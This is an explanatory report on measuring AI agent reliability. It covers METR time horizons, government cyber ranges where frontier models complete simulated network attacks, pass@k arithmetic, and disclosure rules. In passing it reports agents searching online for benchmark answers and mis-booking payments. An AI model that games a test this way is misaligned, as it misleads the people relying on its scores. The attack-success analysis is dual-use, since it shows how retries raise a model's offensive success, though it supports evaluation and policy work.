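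METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. In a set of 100 tasks, one that is impossible to pass would limit even a perfect agent to 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% ones, but readers can't infer their current length from that rate.

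Hamilton's result also doesn't mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord pointed out in his first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. An agent with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the rest would complete 45% of two-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. A constant failure rate fitted to the two-hour result would predict only 4% at eight hours. The failure rate is constant within each kind of task, but it appears to fall overall because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

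Within a single run, the failure rate can rise, as it did in the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues. METR's curve could show a falling rate even if every agent's failure rate rose during each run, as long as tasks differed enough in difficulty.

### Human minutes and agent steps

A minute of human work doesn't correspond to any fixed number of agent steps. METR says agents take fewer actions than people because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish a task's horizon, the number of decisions or actions it requires, from the time horizon that METR measures.

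Human time is also an uneven guide to how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of METR's tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time still predicted difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole. Nguyen and Fithian cite other work that found a much weaker relationship for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

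METR's curve compares different tasks, so it can't show by itself that errors accumulate within a task. Suppose an agent completes half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. If the one-hour tasks take 20 steps and the two-hour tasks take 40, an accuracy of 96.6% per step explains both results, because the longer tasks give the agent more chances to make a mistake. But the two-hour tasks might also take 20 steps and be harder, for people as well as for the agent. The results would then be the same if the agent's accuracy per step fell from 96.6% on the one-hour tasks to 93.3% on the two-hour tasks.

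Tests that chain fixed subtasks together are meant to separate these explanations, but METR deliberately avoids such tasks. It would count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Each step of such a task may well be harder than a step of a short one.

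Repeated runs give some evidence about which explanation is right. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin flip, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same consistency across all 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all its runs agreed in 83% of cases. That figure would have been about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a person.

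Success therefore varies mostly between tasks, not between runs of the same task. Failures could still come from particular steps, because a longer task is more likely to contain a step that the agent can never do. If every minute of work had the same small chance of containing such a step, success would fall with length exactly as in Ord's model, but the agent would either always succeed or always fail at a given task. Running the agent again would then not help, whereas if failures came from random slips, a second or third attempt would often succeed.

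## Cyber tests: isolated challenges and complete attack scenarios

When a task is dangerous, it also matters whether an agent fails through random slips or because there is one step it can never do. Breaking into a company's network usually takes dozens of steps. A developer may find that a model can do most of them separately but seldom completes a whole attack, and conclude that the model does not yet have a dangerous capability.

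This reasoning is risky because success on whole attacks can rise quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested several OpenAI models on its hardest simulated network. GPT-5.6 Sol, launched in July 2026, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, succeeded in every completed run.

### One target or a whole network

In an isolated challenge, the model has one target and one goal. A common format is capture the flag, in which the model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's suite has 95 isolated tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A cyber range, by contrast, is a simulated network of several machines. The model starts with some access and must complete a long series of steps to reach a goal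 such as control of the whole network.

Both scores count whole tasks, so the score on isolated challenges doesn't measure single-step accuracy. The longest isolated challenges would take a human expert more than eight hours. The comparison is between one self-contained job and an operation that combines many.

Models succeeded at isolated tasks first. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reported a 50% success rate on apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks.

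By May 2026, the isolated tasks had become too easy for the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. A newer version of the model, with a token limit 40 times as high, succeeded in six of ten attempts on a cyber range that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

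### From three completions in ten to twelve in twelve

That range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

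Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, since (22 − 0.3 × 32) / 0.7 = 17.7. If the steps came in a fixed order and each was equally likely to end the run, a model that completed 30% of its attempts would average about 12 steps in the unfinished ones. The later steps were therefore probably harder than the early ones, or the model used up its budget before reaching the end.

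AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but it was the harder of the two. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. If accuracy were the same at every step within a range, these results would imply per-step accuracy of 98.4% on The Last Ones and 84.2% on Cooling Tower. The steps clearly differ in size, so the number of steps is a poor guide to a range's difficulty.

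AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth.

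| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
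| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. With ten attempts each, the rise from three to six completions between versions of Mythos Preview is too small to be convincing. The change on Zero Energy is far too large to be chance, but even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Digital Watch also reports two completions for GPT-5.5 instead of three.

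Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error can't explain the difference between the models. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models.

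### How OpenAI and Anthropic report their tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the threshold at which OpenAI requires safeguards even for use inside the company. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. A model that meets the first condition is therefore Critical even if it fails every complete attack scenario.

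OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag test because models had saturated it. Several of the replacements still test models on individual software flaws. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 known flaws in a browser component and gives partial credit for up to 16 stages of progress on each. It pools five attempts per flaw, and reaching the final stage in any one of them earns full credit. Astra scored 100%, though OpenAI warns that the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. Pooling attempts is a sensible way to measure what an attacker could eventually achieve, but the score doesn't show how often a single attempt works.

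Anthropic also emphasizes component skills in the summary of its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The four cyber tests it names focus on flaws in individual programs. Its November benchmark table for the next version included both isolated challenges and complete attack scenarios. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to approved organizations, lacks Fable's strong cyber and biology safeguards.

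| Model | CVE Rediscovery | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 89.6% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 81.3% | 67.6% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.3% | 61.7% |

CVE Rediscovery does not measure the accuracy of individual steps in CyScenarioBench. CVE is the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so CVE Rediscovery presumably asks a model to find flaws already listed there, and finding one can take many steps. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can complete a multi-stage operation. If the 89.6% score on CVE Rediscovery were the accuracy of each step, the 76.3% success rate on CyScenarioBench would imply scenarios of only two or three steps, far too short for a test of long operations.

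The table also lists a score of 61% on CyScenarioBench for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic notes that each lab's scores come from its own set of tasks, so the 15-point gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2 may partly reflect differences in how hard the scenarios were.

### Small gains in components, large gains in scenarios

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' ability to attack computer systems, gives a better comparison. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for two OpenAI models on both isolated challenges and CyScenarioBench.

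| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Success on complete scenarios more than doubled, while the isolated scores rose by 1 to 15 points. Two of the isolated scores reached 100%, so those tests can't measure further improvement. The isolated challenges aren't the steps of the scenarios, and some of the smaller differences may be noise. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol scored 98%, 91% and 56% on the same three types of challenge.

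That earlier assessment shows how a model can be judged less dangerous because it fails at whole tasks. Irregular found that Sol could do very difficult individual tasks and find serious unknown flaws in real systems, but called it "unreliable" at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish. This described Sol accurately but gave little assurance about the next model.

The independent-step model shows why such a limit can disappear quickly. Raising success from 27% to 59% requires cutting the error rate per step by about 60%, however long the scenario is. For a 20-step scenario, step accuracy would have to rise from 93.7% to 97.4%. On longer tasks, smaller gains in step accuracy have large effects. The table below gives the chance of completing a 100-step attack. The last column gives that chance if a person checks the work after every ten steps and has the agent repeat a failed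 stage once.

| Step accuracy | One attempt | At least one success in ten attempts | One attempt with a person checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 5% | 39% | 49% |
| 98% | 13% | 76% | 71% |
| 99% | 37% | 99% | 91% |

A measured success rate of 5% should offer a developer little reassurance, because two more percentage points of step accuracy would raise it to 37%. Even without improvement, the same model would succeed about half the time if a person checked its work. This help would take little extra effort, because the agent would repeat only about a quarter of the stages. A test of what a model can do alone may therefore greatly underestimate what a skilled criminal could do with it.

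An attacker often needs only one success, so pass@k is usually a better guide to the danger than the average. At the April rate of three completions in ten, five independent attempts at The Last Ones would have an 83% chance of at least one completion. Failure in a small number of tests is weak evidence that a model can't do something. In a test of ten independent attempts, a model with a 26% chance of success on each would fail all ten about 5% of the time.

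More attempts help only if the failures come from random slips. In Irregular's earlier assessment, Sol averaged 28% on CyScenarioBench and solved seven of the 11 scenarios at least once. It must have averaged 44% on those seven, so two or three attempts would usually have been enough. On the four it never solved, a person supplying the one missing step might have helped much more than extra attempts, but Irregular's published results don't include such a test.

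Computing budgets matter for the same reason. AISI found that models kept completing more steps of The Last Ones as they used more tokens, and it expected the gains to continue beyond 100 million tokens. A model that fails within a tester's budget might therefore succeed if an attacker spends more. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy cost $50, and at that price an attacker could make 20 attempts for $1,000.

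### Networks with nobody watching

The ranges may instead make models look more dangerous than they are. In April, AISI said its ranges had no active defenders, lacked common security tools and didn't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real company, an intruder noticed early may lose access before getting any further. If defenders had a 2% chance of catching the agent at each of 32 steps, a 60% chance of completing the attack would fall to about 31%. Repeated attempts would also be less useful, because the first failure might prompt the company to fix the weakness.

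The models in Irregular's tests were also weakest at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the 22 isolated challenges, and both must have involved avoiding detection, since it averaged 100% on the other two types of challenge. Its 52% average on avoiding detection covers whole challenges, so it doesn't measure the chance of being caught at each step of an attack. But it suggests that active defenders could lower success rates substantially.

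Irregular also tested Astra on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but none in the hardest group. Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, based partly on its own tests against well-protected browsers and operating systems. The two judgments may differ because "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

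Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges, which addresses part of the objection. The part about defenders still stands, because Thesis9 reports that no security team was watching the network. The NCSC responded without waiting for a test with defenders. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organization. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the agency wants organizations to reassess their resilience now.

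Evidence from outside the ranges is less systematic. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found it unclear how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding flaws in practice, partly because models had saturated the relevant tests. But the number of flaws recorded at 21 organizations jumped when the model came out. AISI reported that one model found a five-step attack on a real system for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

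Many company networks resemble The Last Ones more than a fully hardened target. After the April tests, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. An attacker who can choose among thousands of such companies doesn't need a model that can defeat a good security team.

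## What reporting rules require and what a useful agent report would contain

Some agent tests, including the cyber tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run before a launch, now fall under reporting laws. The EU and three US states require developers of the most powerful models to explain how they assess severe dangers. But neither the EU's code of practice nor California's law, which inspired those in New York and Illinois, requires developers to report success on whole tasks, results of repeated runs or how many steps an agent may take.

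These rules don't cover ordinary performance claims. An agent that gets one in five flight bookings wrong doesn't pose a catastrophic risk, so its developer can choose which score to publish.

### Reports to the EU's AI Office

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These providers must document how they evaluate a model and what results they get. The safety chapter of the European Commission's code of practice (2025) covers this duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that following the code is optional. Providers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The duties took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

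A provider that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on the market, with a short grace period in some cases. The report must include all evaluation results that help explain the model's systemic risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring, and the methods the provider used to bring out the model's full abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces these requirements.

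The AI Office also receives at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation and can ask for more. Each sample may be a complete agent run. Five runs are too few to show how often an agent fails. If an agent fails 10% of its runs, there is a 59% chance that five random runs include no failures.

The public sees much less, because providers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

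The code requires providers to make their evaluations as accurate as they can. It suggests running a test several times under different conditions as one way to demonstrate this, but does not require it. Providers must also test a model with scaffolding and tools that match its expected use. A full description of the test would probably mention any limit on steps or tokens, but the code has no separate entry for these limits. The code lists "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of systemic risk but does not prescribe a way to measure it.

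### State laws and federal guidance in the United States

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, relies more on public disclosure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the text. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The developer sends confidential summaries of risks from its internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

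The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The legislature's findings say reporting should be "standardized", but the law requires only summaries and lets developers choose the format. A developer could therefore report that its model failed to complete a simulated attack without saying whether the model had three attempts or 300.

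New York's amended RAISE Act also requires a public transparency report at deployment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's law, the General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, takes effect the same day, and its wording on the transparency report closely follows California's.

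Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, and is the first state to do so (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, which doesn't require a reliability score, so the audit won't produce one.

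The same limit applies to two laws California enacted in September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for independent verification organizations and the other creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. The audits they cover assess the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law.

Federal guidance on evaluation is voluntary. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published draft practices for automated benchmark tests. The draft covers choosing tests, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results.

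### What developers disclose now

Most agent developers publish little about how they test their products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents for 30 widely used agents, as they stood at the end of 2025. It found capability benchmark results for nine, no internal safety results for 25, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

Only four of the agents had their own system card. Most of the others run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose system card describes the model without the agent builder's scaffold, so a buyer who relies on that card sees results for a different system. Some developers may have better evidence than they publish, and only four of the 30 gave Staufer and colleagues substantive comments on their entries.

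Even the most open developers use different tests. A late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, lists the cyber tests in eight companies' model reports. Anthropic used 23 private challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, while OpenAI used isolated challenges and five network scenarios. xAI used a knowledge test and a public set of challenges. The institute found no cyber tests for the DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba models.

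Developers also count attempts differently. In an earlier comparison, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic reported pass@30 on isolated cyber challenges and OpenAI reported pass@12. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt would score 10% with one attempt, 72% with 12 and 96% with 30. OpenAI used other rules elsewhere, often counting a single attempt on self-improvement tests and taking the consensus of 32 answers on multiple-choice biology questions.

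Each rule can suit its purpose. Allowing many attempts makes sense for estimating what a persistent attacker could do, as in the cyber tests, but readers can't compare the resulting percentages unless they know which rule produced each one.

### Two proposals for better agent tests

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine tests with shared software to make results comparable. Previously, only two of those tests had results for four or more of the models with the same scaffold. They report cost and scaffold alongside accuracy. On a test of scientific data analysis, for example, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs, so a useful report would also state the effort setting.

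An AI-assisted inspection of the logs found problems that the scores did not show. Some agents searched online for the answers to a test instead of doing the task. Others used the wrong credit card to book a flight, which in real use would harm the customer even if the agent later corrected the booking.

Princeton's reliability researchers recommend testing agents with repeated runs and reworded instructions, and retesting them regularly. They also want companies to set minimum levels of consistency and safety before deployment, which they compare to safety standards in aviation. They would set a higher bar for an agent that acts alone than for one whose work a person reviews. Full completion and pass^k matter most when the agent acts alone, while a partial score can be useful when a person reviews the work.

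### A short reporting form

A useful form would combine these proposals with a step score and a task score for the same work. The table lists eleven entries, gives a reason for each, and fills them in for GPT-6 Astra's OSWorld 2.0 result, using OpenAI's launch table. "Blank" means that OpenAI's table doesn't supply the entry, even if the test's own documentation does.

| Entry | Reason | GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0 |
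|---|---|---|
| Test version and definition of a step | Both can differ under the same test name | August release, offline set; step definition blank |
| Step score and task score for the same work, with steps per task | Together they show whether errors cluster or get repaired | Blank |
| Success by task length | An average can hide failure on long tasks | Blank |
| Partial score and full completion | Unfinished work can earn high partial credit | 72.6% partial; full completion blank |
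| Pass@k and pass^k | Succeeding once and succeeding every time are different abilities | Blank |
| Attempts and how the developer combined them | The best of several runs is higher than their average | Highest score at any effort level; number of runs blank |
| Budget in steps, tokens, time and money | A larger budget can turn failure into success | Blank |
| Scaffold | Memory, tools and retries change the result | Official settings for the Claude scores; blank for Astra |
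| Human help | One correction can rescue a whole run | Blank |
| Intervals | Small differences may be chance | Blank |
| Harm done during failed runs | Some failures cost far more than others | Blank |

Seven entries are blank and the other four are incomplete, although OpenAI labeled this result more clearly than its July one. A launch table has little room, so the full form would fit better in a linked appendix. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 comes closer to filling in the form, since it gives full completion and the number of runs.

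Anthropic could add pass@5 and pass^5 without rerunning the test. It ran the test five times, so it only needs to count the tasks that Fable 5.1 completed at least once and those it completed every time. Readers know only that full completion averaged 41.7%, which is compatible with a pass^5 anywhere from about 1% to 42%.

The matched scores take more work to produce. A developer could start the agent from a correct state at each stage of a task, as Jin and colleagues did with software bugs, and then let it run the whole task alone. Comparing the whole-task result with the product of the stage scores would show how well multiplying them predicts that agent's performance, and the logs could help explain any gap.

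A step score also needs the number of steps beside it. Suppose an agent makes an average of one mistake in a ten-step task, so its step accuracy is 90%. If its developer starts counting 40 harmless scrolls as steps, accuracy rises to 98% although the agent hasn't improved. Multiplication largely removes the distortion, since 0.9^10 is 35% and 0.98^50 is 36%. An even simpler figure is the expected number of mistakes per task,

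n × (1 − p),

which is exactly one under both ways of counting. Developers with different definitions of a step could compare this number, as long as they agree on what counts as a mistake.

Results by task length need confidence intervals because each group contains few tasks. If a developer splits 108 tasks into four equal groups and the agent completes about half the tasks in one group, the 95% interval for that group runs from roughly 31% to 69%. Repeating each task would reduce the noise between runs, but the developer would need more tasks to find out whether the result holds for other work of that length.

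The harm entry could be a count of failed runs that left an uncorrected error, such as a mistaken payment, a wrongly deleted file or an incorrect message to a customer. Suppose two agents each fail 10% of refund requests, but one hands its failures to a person and the other pays the wrong customers. Their completion scores are identical, but only the first agent is fit for the job. Successful runs can also do damage, so a developer should record harmful successes separately.

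### Using the figures to deploy an agent

The error rate can help a company decide how often a person should check an agent's work. Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step and m the number of steps between checks. Let R be the cost of one check, measured in steps of work that would cost the same to redo. Checking then costs R / m per step. A stretch contains a mistake with a probability of about e × m, and if the agent has to redo the whole stretch, that adds about e × m per step. The total,

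R / m + e × m,

is lowest when

m = √(R / e).

If a check costs as much as redoing four steps and the agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps, it is best to check about every 20 steps. Reducing the error rate to 0.25% extends the interval to only 40 steps, because each undetected mistake then spoils a longer stretch of work. The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake, that errors are independent and that a longer stretch takes no longer to check. A company should adjust this starting point using its own results, especially if success drops sharply beyond a certain task length.

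Princeton found that newer agents had not consistently become better at predicting which tasks they would fail, even though their average confidence had become more realistic. Checking only the work an agent is unsure about would reduce the amount of review, but a company should first test how well the agent predicts its failures.

Some actions need approval wherever they fall in the sequence. If a person's approval costs $1 and the agent gets an action wrong 0.5% of the time, approval is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than $200. A company can also reduce what a mistake costs. If it holds refunds for a day and can cancel a wrong one for $10, the expected loss falls to five cents per refund, and having a person approve each one would waste money. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common safety violation in Princeton's tests, so payments are a sensible place to start.

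Many products already ask for approval before some actions. Staufer and colleagues found that some coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands, and some browser agents ask before they log in or pay. But users of two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, couldn't easily intervene once a task had started. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents during a run.

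The EU code suggests reasonable times to retest an agent. Providers must update their reports to the AI Office if further training, new tools or more computing power materially changes what a model can do in a way that undermines their case for its safety. For their most capable models, they must normally do so at least every six months. A company that deploys an agent should also retest it on a schedule, because it may not know when the model has changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model weights behind the same access point without notice.

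The number of runs a retest needs depends on how small a decline the company needs to detect. Suppose an agent normally completes 90% of tasks, and the company investigates whenever it completes 84 or fewer in a sample of 100. If the agent's true success rate has fallen to 80%, the company will investigate 87% of the time. If the rate is still 90%, it will investigate unnecessarily 4% of the time. Detecting a fall from 99% to 98% about as reliably would take roughly 1,000 runs.

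### Costs and limits of a fixed form

Repeated tests can be affordable. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 per run, so 100 runs on tasks like theirs would cost less than $200. Longer tasks cost much more. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on the UK's hardest cyber range cost $50 in computing, and at that price, running 100 tasks five times each would cost $25,000. That would be a small expense for a company with over $500 million in revenue, which SB 53 requires to summarize its risk assessments, but a large one for a university lab. Smaller developers could repeat a random sample of tasks and report wider intervals.

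Labeling individual steps may be the larger burden because it takes human time. At one minute per step, a person needs about 17 hours to label 1,000 steps. Reporting rules could reasonably require matched scores for only a sample of tasks, and exempt tasks that can't be sensibly divided into steps.

Publishing more detail can also spoil a test, as Princeton found when agents looked up GAIA's answers online. A developer can publish its methods and totals while keeping the tasks private, but then outsiders can't verify the results. Giving auditors access to the tasks and full logs would help, and the EU code already does this to some extent with its random samples. Princeton also suggests creating new versions of a task by renaming fields or changing the order of results, so that memorized answers no longer work.

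Any published score can become a target. A developer could improve its step accuracy by counting trivial steps, its pass^k by dropping tasks with mixed results, or its safety record by making the agent refuse difficult work. The form makes two of these tactics easier to spot, because trivial steps increase the number of steps per task and refusals lower full completion. Dropped tasks are harder to detect, so developers should set the task list before testing and report every exclusion.

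Step accuracy would be a poor way to rank agents even if reports included the number of steps. One agent may take 40 actions to click through a website, while another does the same job in three by writing a short program. A mistake in the program could ruin the whole job, whereas the first agent might undo a wrong click at once. Buyers should compare the two on how often they complete the whole job, what they cost and what harm they cause. Developers can use the step scores to find where their own agent fails.

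A form written into law could soon be out of date. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed California's two auditing laws partly because national and international standards were still developing. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that acting too early can lock in ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

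These concerns are a good reason not to name specific tests in legislation. OpenAI has already retired its capture-the-flag test, and a law that required it would now produce scores of little use. The number of attempts, the budget and the share of tasks completed will probably stay relevant much longer. Lawmakers could require developers to disclose those facts for any agent test they cite, and let a standards body revise the detailed form. California has a similar arrangement for the definitions in SB 53, which its Department of Technology must review every year.
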